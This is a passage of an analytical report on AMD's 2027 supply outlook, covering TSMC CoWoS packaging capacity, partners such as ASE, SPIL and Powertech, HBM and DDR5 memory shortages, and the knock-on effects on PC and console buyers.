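Talks with other foundries can still help AMD before it buys any wafers from them. When customers have no other supplier, most of those TSMC can't serve will wait, so TSMC loses little by building too few fabs. In the earlier example, halving the profit TSMC loses on each unit of unmet demand reduces the capacity it builds from 150 units to 133. A foundry that could credibly take those orders would give TSMC a reason to build the other 17 units. Samsung reportedly hopes to turn its memory sales to AMD into processor orders, according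 to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

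## Packaging and AMD's other Taiwan partners: ASE, Powertech and Phison

AMD will probably get enough advanced packaging to ship many more accelerators in 2027. Analysts expect its use of TSMC's main packaging method for large AI chips to about triple from 2026. Packaging for Venice, AMD's newest server CPU, is less certain. AMD relies on outside packaging companies for most of that work, and they are expanding more slowly than analysts expected. AMD therefore has to package some Venice chips on TSMC lines that could otherwise be used for accelerators.

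### How CoWoS joins processors and memory

The MI455X exchanges 22.3 terabytes of data a second with 12 stacks of HBM4, according to TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026). Each stack has 2,048 data connections, so the package needs 24,576 of them, each carrying about 7 billion bits a second. The lines on an ordinary circuit board are too wide for that many to fit between neighbouring chips.

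CoWoS gets around this with a layer of very fine wiring called an interposer. TSMC uses microscopic solder bumps to attach the dies and memory stacks to a wafer of interposers. It then cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate. Different companies can do these two steps, so TSMC can pass part of a job to another company when its lines are full.

TSMC originally made each interposer from one piece of silicon. The newer CoWoS-L uses mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges only where the dies need dense wiring. This reduces cost and warping and allows larger packages with more memory, as 华尔街见闻 explains in *谁在抢CoWoS？*

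AMD uses CoWoS-L for the MI455X, but TSMC first has to bond eight compute dies directly on top of two larger base dies. That bonding process, called SoIC, has its own capacity limit. Investors expect TSMC to reach 15,000 to 20,000 SoIC wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to double that by the end of 2027.

CoWoS became a bottleneck partly because packages grew. Chipmakers measure them against the reticle limit, about 858 square millimetres, which is the largest area a chip-printing machine normally exposes at once. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in September that a 300-millimetre wafer yields only four or five nine-reticle packages (金融界, *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”*, 2026). The wafer has about nine times the area of one such package, but large rectangles leave much of a circle empty.

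Larger packages with more memory also slow the machines down and take longer to test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). A new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, and new machines take six to eight months to arrive. TSMC is already developing packages of 9 and 14 reticles. As packages grow, the number of finished accelerators rises more slowly than the number of wafers.

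### How much capacity there is, and who gets it

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The table combines figures for 2023 to 2025 collected by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, with later estimates from investors and analysts.

| Year | TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
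| 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The 2026 range comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). It includes Morgan Stanley's September estimate of 130,000 and the 125,000 that Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, gave in March as TSMC's target. The 2027 and 2028 figures come from Morgan Stanley. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed a similar figure for 2027 to market talk.

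These estimates may share sources, so their agreement is weak evidence. A better check is TSMC's statement in May that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about 19 times. If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth rate implies at most about 10,600 in 2022, which is consistent with the 13,000 to 16,000 estimated for the end of 2023.

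If TSMC expands steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 at the end of 2027, it will average about 165,000 a month in 2027, or about 2 million over the year. Morgan Stanley expects customers to need 2.5 million, including wafers that other companies package.

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share | Wafers in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,222,000 | 49% |
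| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 19% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 345,000 | 14% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell | 26,000 | 2% | 90,000 | 4% |
| Others | 118,000 | 8% | 188,000 | 7% |
| Total | 1,394,000 | | 2,509,000 | |

AMD would use 2.7 times as many wafers as in 2026, and Nvidia's supply would still grow by 57%. AMD's gain therefore needn't reduce anyone else's supply, although rivals might otherwise have used some of the extra wafers. Morgan Stanley had already forecast in August that AMD's share would rise and Nvidia's would fall, linking the change to processors for AI agents (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

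About three quarters of AMD's 215,000 extra wafers in 2027 would go to its Venice CPUs. Morgan Stanley expects Venice to use 210,000 wafers that year, up from 50,000 in 2026. Subtracting those from AMD's totals leaves 80,000 wafers for accelerators in 2026 and 135,000 in 2027, an increase of 69%. This supports the view that AMD could fulfil much of Su's pledge with CPUs.

Wafer growth is only a rough guide to growth in AI computing power. The MI455X has roughly twice the computing power of AMD's previous accelerators, so computing power could grow by more than 69% even if fewer of the new packages fit on each wafer. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to make between 1 million and 1.3 million MI450-series accelerators in 2027. Customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts, which works out to 2.3 to 3 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of CPUs, networking and cooling. That is plausible,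 so the packaging forecast is consistent with the customers' plans.

### Su's satisfaction in May and the shortage since

*Lisa Su's Taiwan Trip* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that on 22 May 2026 Su said AMD was satisfied with its current CoWoS supply from TSMC and that memory was becoming another pressure point. She had met TSMC's chief executive that week and had little reason to complain about him in public. But her satisfaction with the supply is also believable, because AMD's accelerators needed far less packaging then than they will in 2027. By October, she said the whole industry needed more packaging.

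Other reports from the second half of 2026 describe a continuing shortage. In July, Wei called TSMC's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In June, investors had expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. That forecast could still be right, since a 10% shortfall would also keep every line full.

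TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Such an increase would barely affect demand, so the shortage would remain until TSMC or others added capacity. A CoWoS wafer sold for around $10,000 in April, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). Each wafer holds about nine MI450-series accelerators, so a 20% rise would add about $220 to the current cost of roughly $1,100 per accelerator, and each accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to buy 210,000 wafers from TSMC in 2027, on which the rise would cost $420 million, or 1% of AMD's likely production costs.

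### What AMD's 10 billion dollars pays for

AMD announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan on 21 May 2026, mainly to expand advanced packaging. Its announcement, AMD (2026), links the plan to these companies:

| Companies | Work for AMD |
|---|---|
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Developing and qualifying bridge-based packaging on wafers, for Venice |
| Powertech | Bridge-based packaging on panels |
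| Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus | Substrates |
| Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec | Building Helios systems |
| AIC | Mechanical design of Helios racks and trays |

ASE, SPIL and Powertech are working on what AMD calls the Elevated Fanout Bridge, or EFB. In EFB, a small piece of silicon connects two neighbouring dies where they need dense wiring, and cheaper material carries the other connections. CoWoS-L is based on the same idea. The bridge is "elevated" because it sits above the substrate, whereas Intel's competing method, EMIB, embeds it in the substrate. AMD has used EFB since 2021, when it connected processors to memory in the MI200 accelerators, but now has to get several suppliers to use it in much larger volumes.

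AMD hasn't disclosed how much each company will receive, or whether any of them will receive money directly. According to The Next Web's *AMD commits more than $10bn to Taiwan’s AI ecosystem* (2026), it also hasn't published a schedule or said how much is for buildings and equipment and how much for running costs. Spending on new packaging machines would add capacity, but if the $10 billion includes ordinary purchases of packaging and substrates, AMD would have spent much of it anyway, since making its products will probably cost $42 billion in 2027 alone.

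AMD also uses the word "Taiwan" loosely, as its list of partners includes Sanmina, an American company that assembles electronics in several countries. Su's promise in October to raise the $10 billion is therefore weak evidence of additional packaging in 2027, especially as she gave no new total.

Powertech is the clearest case of AMD paying for new capacity. AMD had invested in Powertech's panel line by mid-July, according to DIGITIMES's *力成攜博通擴大AI AISC版圖 4億美元合資新加坡FOPLP產線* (2026), which doesn't give the amount. Powertech and Broadcom plan to spend $400 million on a joint panel-packaging venture in Singapore. If the line AMD invested in costs about the same, it would account for only 4% of the $10 billion.

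### Why server CPUs are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor

Earlier EPYC processors connected their dies through wiring in an ordinary substrate and did not need advanced packaging such as CoWoS. With Venice, AMD began using bridges to move more data between dies with less power. Nvidia's new Vera server CPU also uses a version of CoWoS. Server CPUs therefore began competing for advanced packaging when accelerators were already using all TSMC could supply.

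TSMC gives accelerators priority, so designers of server CPUs have turned to ASE, SPIL and the American company Amkor for packaging similar to TSMC's CoWoS, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Such companies are called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL together to have more of this packaging capacity than Amkor for the first time in 2027. AMD named ASE and SPIL as partners for Venice in its May announcement but did not mention Amkor, so any claim that Amkor works on AMD's chips rests on supply-chain reports.

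Server CPUs are easier to move to new packaging suppliers than accelerators are, because CPU packages contain no HBM. A packaging failure wastes expensive dies in both a Venice processor and an MI455X, but it also wastes the MI455X's 12 memory stacks. AMD can therefore let newer suppliers gain experience on CPUs and keep its accelerators with TSMC, which has packaged such products for years.

The move has been slower than analysts expected. In June, Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD would make 6.75 million Venice processors in 2027, up from 1.25 million in 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs*). By September, Morgan Stanley had cut its 2027 forecast from 5.6 million to 4.4 million because packaging outside TSMC was ramping up slowly. The new forecast is about a third below June's but still 3.5 times the volume forecast for 2026.

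Morgan Stanley also estimates that TSMC will have to use about 80,000 CoWoS-L wafers for Venice in 2027, some of which would otherwise go to AMD's accelerators. Its figures are consistent if AMD uses TSMC's 210,000 wafers as follows and sends the remaining 135,000 elsewhere.

| Where AMD packages its chips in 2027 | Accelerators | Venice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 130,000 wafers | 80,000 wafers | 210,000 wafers |
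| ASE, SPIL, Amkor and others | None | 135,000 wafers | 135,000 wafers |

If the outside companies could take over all 80,000 Venice wafers, TSMC could use the freed capacity to package another 600,000 to 800,000 accelerators. That would increase the number AMD now seems likely to make by more than half. But AMD would also need the processor dies and HBM for them, and TSMC could give the freed capacity to Nvidia instead. The estimate is an upper limit on AMD's gain, but it shows why a packaging delay for CPUs can reduce the supply of GPUs.

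A shortfall in Venice would not necessarily reduce AMD's CPU sales by the same amount, because AMD can still sell the previous generation of EPYC, which uses simpler packaging, to customers who need processors quickly. In November, two months after Morgan Stanley's cut, AMD forecast that its server revenue would double in 2027. Either the packaging companies had made progress by then, or AMD was counting on higher prices and older products to make up for the shortfall.

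TSMC is looking for help with accelerators too. TrendForce reported in July that TSMC may outsource to ASE some of the first step of CoWoS, which attaches chips to the interposer wafer, and may buy interposers from two other Taiwanese chipmakers, UMC and Vanguard. The information about both plans comes from unnamed sources in a Taiwanese newspaper. The plans would help most if TSMC's shortage is in those steps and not in testing or final assembly.

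### What a rectangular panel gains

Powertech, a Taiwanese company that mainly packages and tests memory, is preparing to package AMD's chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. The method is called fan-out panel-level packaging (FOPLP). "Fan-out" means the wiring spreads beyond the edges of the die, which leaves room for more connections.

Neither AMD nor Powertech has announced the panel's dimensions. A common industry size is 510 by 515 millimetres, or 262,650 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of $\pi \times 150^2$, or about 70,700 square millimetres, so a panel of that size is about 3.7 times as large.

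The gain in finished packages is greater because rectangles fit a rectangular panel better than they fit a circle. The table's figures are based on a simple cutting grid and leave out the narrow gaps and margins that real production needs.

| Size of each package | Fit on a wafer | Fit on a panel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm square | 21 | 100 | 4.8 times |
| 88 mm square (about nine reticles) | 5 | 25 | 5 times |

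With the smaller packages, the manufacturer uses 74% of the wafer and 95% of the panel. Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast for Venice implies about 21 processors per wafer, so the first row is probably closer to the CPUs that AMD would make at Powertech. Intel's newest bridge method, EMIB-T, offers a similar gain in practice. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rectangular EMIB-T substrate yields 16 nine-reticle packages, about four times as many as a CoWoS wafer.

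A panel line doesn't necessarily produce five times as many packages a month, though. Each panel takes longer to fill, because a machine has to place 100 sets of dies instead of 21. The large format helps most in steps that treat the whole surface at once, such as coating, curing and plating.

### Warping and yield

A package contains silicon, copper and plastics, which expand by different amounts when heated. As the panel cools after each step, the layers pull against one another and it bends. If it bends to a radius of curvature $R$, the height of the bow across a distance $L$ is approximately

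$$h = \frac{L^2}{8R}$$

so doubling the distance quadruples the bow. At a radius of 25 metres, a 300-millimetre wafer rises by less than half a millimetre. A panel is about 725 millimetres from corner to corner, and across that distance it would rise by 2.6 millimetres, nearly six times as much. Machines then struggle to hold the panel flat, the equipment that prints the wiring loses focus, and dies move slightly so that wires miss their contacts. Manufacturers reduce the problem by mounting panels on stiff glass carriers and choosing plastics that expand less, but they have to adjust the whole process again for each new product.

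TSMC's CoWoS yields exceed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If a new panel line had a yield of 85%, each panel would still produce 85 good packages, four times as many as a wafer. But AMD would get only 850 processors from 1,000 sets of good dies, compared with 980 from a line with TSMC's yield. That loss would be worth accepting if AMD had dies waiting for packaging, but if 2-nanometre wafers were scarcer than packaging, moving work to the panel line would leave AMD with fewer CPUs.

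Powertech can limit the waste by building and testing the wiring first and attaching dies only where it works. Faults that appear during or after attachment would still waste working dies.

### Powertech's mid-2027 deadline

In May, AMD said it and Powertech had qualified the industry's first panel-based EFB connection. Passing AMD's tests is a long way from producing in quantity at an acceptable cost. In July, Powertech's chairman, D.K. Tsai, said the AMD project was on schedule and he was confident of volume production by mid-2027, DIGITIMES reports in *力成FOPLP攜超微拚2027年首家量產 偕同博通衝光通訊商機* (2026). He expects Powertech to be the first company to mass-produce an AI product this way. In late October, DIGITIMES's *力成轉型AI先進封裝「戰略夥伴」 面板級、FCBGA依序量產* (2026) still listed panel-level packaging among Powertech's coming products.

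Powertech would be first, which is a reason to doubt the date. TSMC has far more experience with large packages, yet it plans only pilot production of its own panel method, CoPoS, for mid-2027, and analysts expect full production in 2028 or 2029. But CoPoS is for very large accelerators, and Powertech may be attempting something easier.

It isn't certain which AMD chip will use the panels. When AMD made its announcement in May, Tsai mentioned "next-generation processors like 'Venice'". TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in July that Powertech might instead package processors based on Zen 7, the successor to Venice's design, with trial production in late 2026. Both accounts concern CPUs, not Instinct accelerators, so a successful panel line would help accelerator supply only indirectly, by moving CPUs off other packaging lines.

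The output lost to a delay depends mainly on the delay's length, because production starts low. If Powertech planned to start in July 2027 and increase production steadily to full speed over six months, starting three months late would leave it half as much time before the end of the year and let it reach only half speed. It would then produce a quarter of what it had planned for 2027. With a six-month delay, it would produce nothing that year.

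Powertech's capacity isn't public. Assuming a line of 1,000 panels a month, 100 processors per panel and an 85% yield, Powertech would make about 255,000 processors by the end of 2027 if it started on time and 64,000 if it started three months late. The loss of 191,000 processors would equal about 4% of Morgan Stanley's 4.4 million forecast for Venice, or 13% if the line were three times as large. But the bank's breakdown of packaging capacity outside TSMC lists ASE, SPIL and Amkor, not Powertech, so a delay there might not reduce its forecast at all. Slow progress at ASE and SPIL is a greater danger to AMD's 2027 supply.

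### Phison's connection to AMD

Phison, another Taiwanese company, designs controllers for flash storage. A controller is the chip in a solid-state drive that assigns data to locations in the memory, corrects errors and spreads wear across the memory. Phison doesn't package processors or make the HBM that sits beside an accelerator.

Phison's confirmed work with AMD concerns PC storage. When AMD introduced the first PC platform with the faster PCIe 4.0 connection in 2019, Phison supplied the controller for the first consumer drives that could use it. In 2022, AMD worked with Phison again, and with the memory maker Micron, on drives for PCIe 5.0. These partnerships help AMD because customers have little reason to buy a processor with a faster connection until drives can use it. Drive makers normally buy the controllers, and PC and server makers buy the finished drives, so the partnerships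 don't mean that AMD buys Phison's controllers.

No public evidence shows that Phison took part in Su's October meetings. Reports of her day in Taipei mention Foxconn, Asus, Acer, Quanta and TSMC, but not Phison. AMD's May announcement doesn't mention Phison either, although it includes suppliers as specialised as AIC. Taiwanese financial media often group companies as "concept stocks" of a large customer on the basis of anything from a signed order to a compatible product, so being on such a list would not show that Phison supplies parts for Helios.

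Phison could still benefit from AMD's expansion because AI servers need fast drives to load models and store results. A shortage of those drives could delay server installations, but server makers can choose among several brands, some of which use their own controllers. Phison therefore has much less influence over AMD's 2027 supply than TSMC, ASE or SPIL.

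## Memory for AI chips and for PCs

AMD will probably get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the accelerators it plans to make in 2027, but it has little chance of getting much more. A shortage of ordinary DDR5 may be the bigger risk to Su's pledge, because customers can't run server CPUs without it. The same companies make the memory for PCs and consoles, so buyers of those machines are already paying for part of AI's growth.

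### Su's warning and her day in Seoul

During her October trip, Su told reporters that "memory is overall supply-constrained", according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). An overall shortage matters to AMD because it depends on two kinds of memory. AMD buys the HBM that goes beside its accelerators, while computer makers and cloud companies usually buy the DDR5 that goes with its CPUs. A DDR5 shortage can therefore reduce AMD's sales even if AMD has every part it ordered.

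Su cut a planned two-day visit to South Korea to one day because of urgent business in Washington, according to 헤럴드경제's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026). She had not met SK hynix on her previous visit, in March, and her meeting with its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, was reportedly their first in Korea. She said at the gamers' event that day that AMD had no choice but to depend on the Korean supply chain.

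Su also told reporters that both companies were giving AMD excellent support and that the HBM partnership would last for several generations of memory, 권 reports. But nobody announced a new contract, volume or price, so there is no public evidence that she secured any additional HBM.

She spent much longer at Samsung than with SK hynix. 권 and 황 point out that SK hynix sells a large share of its HBM to Nvidia, while Samsung is trying to win more business from several customers, including AMD. That gives Samsung a stronger reason than SK hynix to court AMD, but the length of a dinner is weak evidence of how many memory stacks Samsung will supply.

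### Why HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte

To make HBM, a memory maker first builds memory cells on a silicon wafer, much as it does for any DRAM. It then makes thousands of tiny vertical holes in each die and fills them with copper. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals through the silicon to the dies above and below. The maker grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, cuts it into dies, and stacks them on a base die that controls them.

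AMD and SK hynix developed the first HBM together and completed it in 2014. AMD first sold it in 2015 in the Radeon R9 Fury X, a graphics card for gamers.

HBM uses more wafer area than DDR5 partly because the vias and the very wide connection to the processor take up space. TrendForce estimated in March 2024 that an HBM die was 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity made on the same process. Stacking also wastes good silicon, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%, of stacks will work.

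If HBM dies are $a$ times as large and the maker's yield is $y$ times that of DDR5, the wafer area needed per working gigabyte is

$$r = \frac{a}{y}$$

times that of DDR5. TrendForce put HBM yields 20% to 30% below those of DDR5, which gives a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.1. Micron, the third large memory maker, published a higher figure the same month. It said HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, took about three times as much wafer supply as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and that it expected a still higher ratio for HBM4. Micron benefits when customers believe memory is scarce, but it also knows its own production lines. Its ratio may include losses that TrendForce's two figures leave out, such as dies that work but are too slow for HBM.

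At Micron's ratio, a factory that moves 30 of its 100 wafers from DDR5 to HBM gives up 30 units of ordinary memory and gains 10 units of HBM. World memory output therefore falls even though every machine keeps running. The effect on PCs lasts until memory makers add enough factory space to replace the capacity they moved to HBM.

DDR5 prices also affect what AMD pays for HBM. Ignoring stacking costs, a memory maker earns more from HBM than from DDR5 only if HBM sells for over three times as much per gigabyte. For example, if DDR5 doubles from 10 to 20 per gigabyte, a maker selling HBM at 40 would need to charge at least 60, or it would earn more by switching wafers back to DDR5. AMD can avoid that increase only where a contract has already fixed its price.

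### One Helios rack, measured in laptops

Each MI455X carries 432 gigabytes of HBM4. A Helios rack contains 72 of these accelerators, so it holds 31,104 gigabytes, as much memory as 1,944 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

The comparison understates the effect on PCs because it counts only the finished memory. The table also counts the wafers.

| Wafer area per gigabyte, compared with DDR5 | Laptops whose memory the same wafers could supply |
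|---|---|
| Equal | 1,944 |
| 2 times (close to TrendForce's upper estimate) | 3,888 |
| 3 times (Micron's figure for HBM3E) | 5,832 |

If all of the 1 million to 1.3 million AMD accelerators in Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast carry 432 gigabytes of memory, the wafers used for that memory could instead make enough for 81 million to 105 million laptops at Micron's ratio. That is about a third of the roughly 285 million PCs shipped in 2025.

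AMD's pledge won't necessarily cut the supply of PCs by a third, because memory makers can also take wafers from phone memory or build new lines, and Nvidia would probably buy much of the HBM if AMD didn't.

AMD's server CPUs may need even more DRAM than its accelerators. The largest Venice models have 16 memory channels. With one 64-gigabyte module in each, a processor has 1,024 gigabytes of DDR5, as much as 64 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. If all 4.4 million Venice processors that Morgan Stanley expects in 2027 had that much, they would use as much memory as 282 million laptops, about a year's worth of PCs. With 32-gigabyte modules, the total would be half that. Much of this demand isn't new, since the same customers would otherwise buy memory for older servers. Even so, selling more CPUs instead of GPUs might not relieve the pressure on PC memory at all.

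### AMD's contracts and the supply left for 2027

AMD's best-documented HBM4 arrangement is with Samsung, which it named its priority supplier for the MI455X when the two companies signed a memorandum in March. That designation commits AMD to favour Samsung but doesn't guarantee AMD a fixed number of stacks. In late July Su said the formal purchase contract was almost complete, according to DIGITIMES's *超微與三星HBM4大單即將落地* (2026). Korean reports of her October visit still refer to the March memorandum and give no contract terms. The companies may have signed without announcing it, as suppliers often do, and AMD was already shipping MI455X systems that use HBM4.

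| Supplier | State of its HBM4 | Known arrangement with AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Shipping in volume | Priority supplier for the MI455X; contract almost complete in July |
| SK hynix | Shipping in volume | Supplies AMD, according to Su; no published contract |
| Micron | Shipping in volume | None announced for HBM4 |

The production status comes from *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4* (2026), an industry survey in the Taiwanese financial magazine 理財周刊. It also reports that SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with about ten main customers, without naming them. AMD could be one of them, but on the day Su met Kwak, 헤럴드경제 treated a new HBM4 partnership between AMD and SK hynix as an open question. Micron supplied HBM3E for AMD's previous accelerators, so AMD could probably qualify Micron's HBM4 faster than a new supplier's. Su named only Samsung and SK hynix, but she was speaking in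 Seoul, where she had an obvious reason to thank Korean companies.

Having two suppliers is good evidence that AMD can carry out its existing plan. Expanding that plan in mid-2027 would be much harder, because HBM takes longer to make than DDR5 and other buyers have already reserved most of the memory. By June, cloud companies had taken all the 2027 supply that makers offered under long-term agreements, according to DIGITIMES's *CSP巨擘搶完2027記憶體LTA產能 AI動能再鎖定至2028* (2026). Several suppliers told DIGITIMES that the shortage might be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

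方 (2026) reports in *美光訂單確保產能，記憶體晶片短缺恐延續至2028年* that Micron has committed more than three quarters of its capacity for its 2027 financial year, which ends around August. Buyers without a commitment will compete for the rest. The long-term agreements help AMD's largest customers, since a cloud company that has reserved its own DDR5 can fill the EPYC servers it orders. A business that buys a few hundred servers from Dell or HPE depends on the memory those companies have secured, and could find that processors are available but memory for them is not.

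### Whether prices have peaked

Memory makers' record revenue in the spring came almost entirely from higher prices. 理財周刊, citing TrendForce, reports that sales of server DRAM rose 53% in the second quarter of 2026 to $75.6 billion, while average contract prices rose 53% to 58%. Together, these figures imply that the amount of memory shipped was flat or fell by as much as 3%. Makers' inventories were also historically low.

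DIGITIMES reported on 3 November 2026, in *DDR5價格連9月漲、較2025年底已翻倍 PC供應鏈卡在HBM排擠效應*, that the bulk price of DDR5 memory for PCs had risen for nine months in a row and doubled since the end of 2025. Prices had already climbed steeply in the last months of 2025.

Some people in the industry think the price rise is nearly over. Jason Chen, Acer's chairman, said in September that DDR4, the older kind of memory, was in surplus and that DDR5 supply had improved. He also said that Chinese makers were adding capacity and that a continuous shortage was unlikely, according to 上報's *記憶體真的缺貨？宏碁董座曝市場真相* (2026). The head of Phison, the storage-controller company, publicly disagreed and joked that only Acer wasn't suffering, according to 吳 in NOWnews. Both men have a commercial interest, since Acer buys memory and wants customers to keep buying PCs, while Phison can earn more when storage is expensive. DDR5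 prices kept rising in the following weeks, which supports Phison's side so far.

In November the chairman of Transcend, which sells memory modules and drives, predicted that prices would stay flat in the short term. Winbond's chairman had urged fellow memory makers to restrain their prices and profits, DIGITIMES reports. His unease deserves some weight because Winbond gains from high prices.

| Forecaster | Expectation |
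|---|---|
| Acer's chairman, September | Memory may cost less in 2027 than in 2026; PC prices steadier from the second half of 2027 at the earliest |
| 方, October | Shortage lasts until 2028 |
| Intel, by November | No improvement in 2027 |
| SK hynix, by November | Shortage lasts until 2030 |
| Transcend's chairman, November | Prices flat in the short term |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Memory can remain scarce after prices stop rising if prices are high enough to drive buyers away. PC and phone makers have responded to high prices by putting less memory in each device, and by September even server buyers were turning to smaller modules. A surplus of DDR4 also doesn't help AMD's new servers, because DDR4 modules don't work in machines designed for DDR5.

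New memory supply may reach PCs before AI data centres. TechNews reported in June that new American memory plants were at least a year from production and that some buyers were avoiding Chinese memory over national security concerns. Companies that can use Chinese DDR5 in ordinary PCs will get relief first. HBM needs through-silicon vias, stacking equipment and months of testing with each accelerator, so a flat DDR5 price in November is a poor guide to how much HBM AMD can buy in 2027.

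AI developers could also reduce demand by using memory more efficiently. In September the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which 理財周刊 says needs a quarter of the HBM its predecessor did. DeepSeek achieved this by shrinking the KV cache, which stores earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a conversation from the start. The model's parameters also occupy HBM, so an operator's total saving may be smaller. If every developer matched the full saving, use of AI would have to grow fourfold before demand for HBM returned to its old level. Agents could produce that growth, but probably not immediately, so better software is a more plausible source of early relief than new factories.

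### The complaint from PC and console buyers

Su's pledge offers almost nothing to people who want a computer. TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027* explains that the extra chips are for AI and data centres, and that AMD may give less attention to Ryzen processors for PCs and Radeon graphics cards as a result. PC buyers share the cost of the AI expansion through higher memory prices, whether or not they use AI.

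If memory accounts for 15% of the cost of building a PC, doubling its price raises the total by 15%. Chen expected PC prices to rise by 5% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026 alone. By June, Apple's chief executive had announced price rises across its new products. Micron, which had sold memory to home users under the name Crucial for decades, announced in December 2025 that it would leave that business to concentrate on larger customers.

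Buyers are also waiting longer for new products. In September, 商傳媒, the outlet that published 方's report, said that Nvidia's RTX 60 graphics cards would not arrive until 2028. Some graphics card makers have been running out of Nvidia's current chips, and distributors have offered them the RTX 3060, which dates from 2021. The delays leave gamers with fewer alternatives to AMD while AMD's own cards are getting more expensive.

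AMD's financial results add to the impression that it has moved away from gaming. Its gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier to $773 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). Yet four weeks before those results, Su told an audience of gamers in Seoul that gaming was central to AMD.

Then, in early December, Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said weaker PC demand was "going to free up more memory for server", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *AMD chief suggests it's good fewer people can afford RAM*. The headline goes further than Papermaster did, since he predicted where memory would go without calling the result good. But gamers understandably took offence, because their inability to afford a PC helps AMD sell more profitable chips to other customers.

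### What memory explains and what AMD chose

AMD replies that expensive components have reduced what consumers buy. Su told analysts in November that consumers were more sensitive to price and that AMD had seen "a bit of a slowdown in the sell-through", meaning sales from shops to customers. AMD is planning for a double-digit fall in the whole PC market in 2027, but it expects to do better than that with new Ryzen processors and more sales to businesses. Papermaster was gloomier about AMD's own sales a month later. Roach (2026), in *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’*, reports that he forecast a fall in AMD's revenue from PC chips over the next year, with declines across the range. AMD could still beat the market if its sales fell by less than everyone else's.

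He is right that a smaller PC market would free some memory. If PC makers sold 10% fewer machines than in 2025, each with 16 gigabytes, that would free enough DDR5 for about 450,000 Venice processors with a terabyte each, a tenth of Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027. Memory makers could make this switch fairly easily because server modules can use the same kinds of DRAM dies. If they used the wafers for HBM instead, they could supply about 350,000 accelerators, provided they had enough stacking equipment. AMD would have to share either gain with Intel, Nvidia and other chip companies.

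Slow sales in shops support AMD's account. If AMD were cutting the supply of PC chips to make server chips, shops would run out of Ryzen processors while customers still wanted them. AMD's revenue from PC chips grew 7% in the third quarter, to $2.9 billion, mainly because of processors for laptops and mini PCs. That growth could have come from higher prices rather than more chips, but it is hard to reconcile with AMD abandoning PCs.

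Memory explains less of the 40% fall in gaming, which AMD also attributes to the age of the current consoles. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X and S, which use AMD chips, went on sale in November 2020, and console sales usually decline late in a generation because most interested buyers already own one. In February 2026 AMD told investors to expect a significant double-digit fall in its console chip revenue that year because the cycle was entering its seventh year.

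The comparison with 2025 also exaggerates the decline. AMD's gaming revenue was about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost three times the $462 million it earned a year earlier. The $773 million it earned in 2026 was still two thirds above the 2024 figure. Sony and Microsoft decide how many console chips to order, and there is no sign that AMD refused to fill their orders. Expensive memory has probably made the decline steeper by raising console prices, but AMD reports console chips and graphics cards together, so outsiders can't separate the effects.

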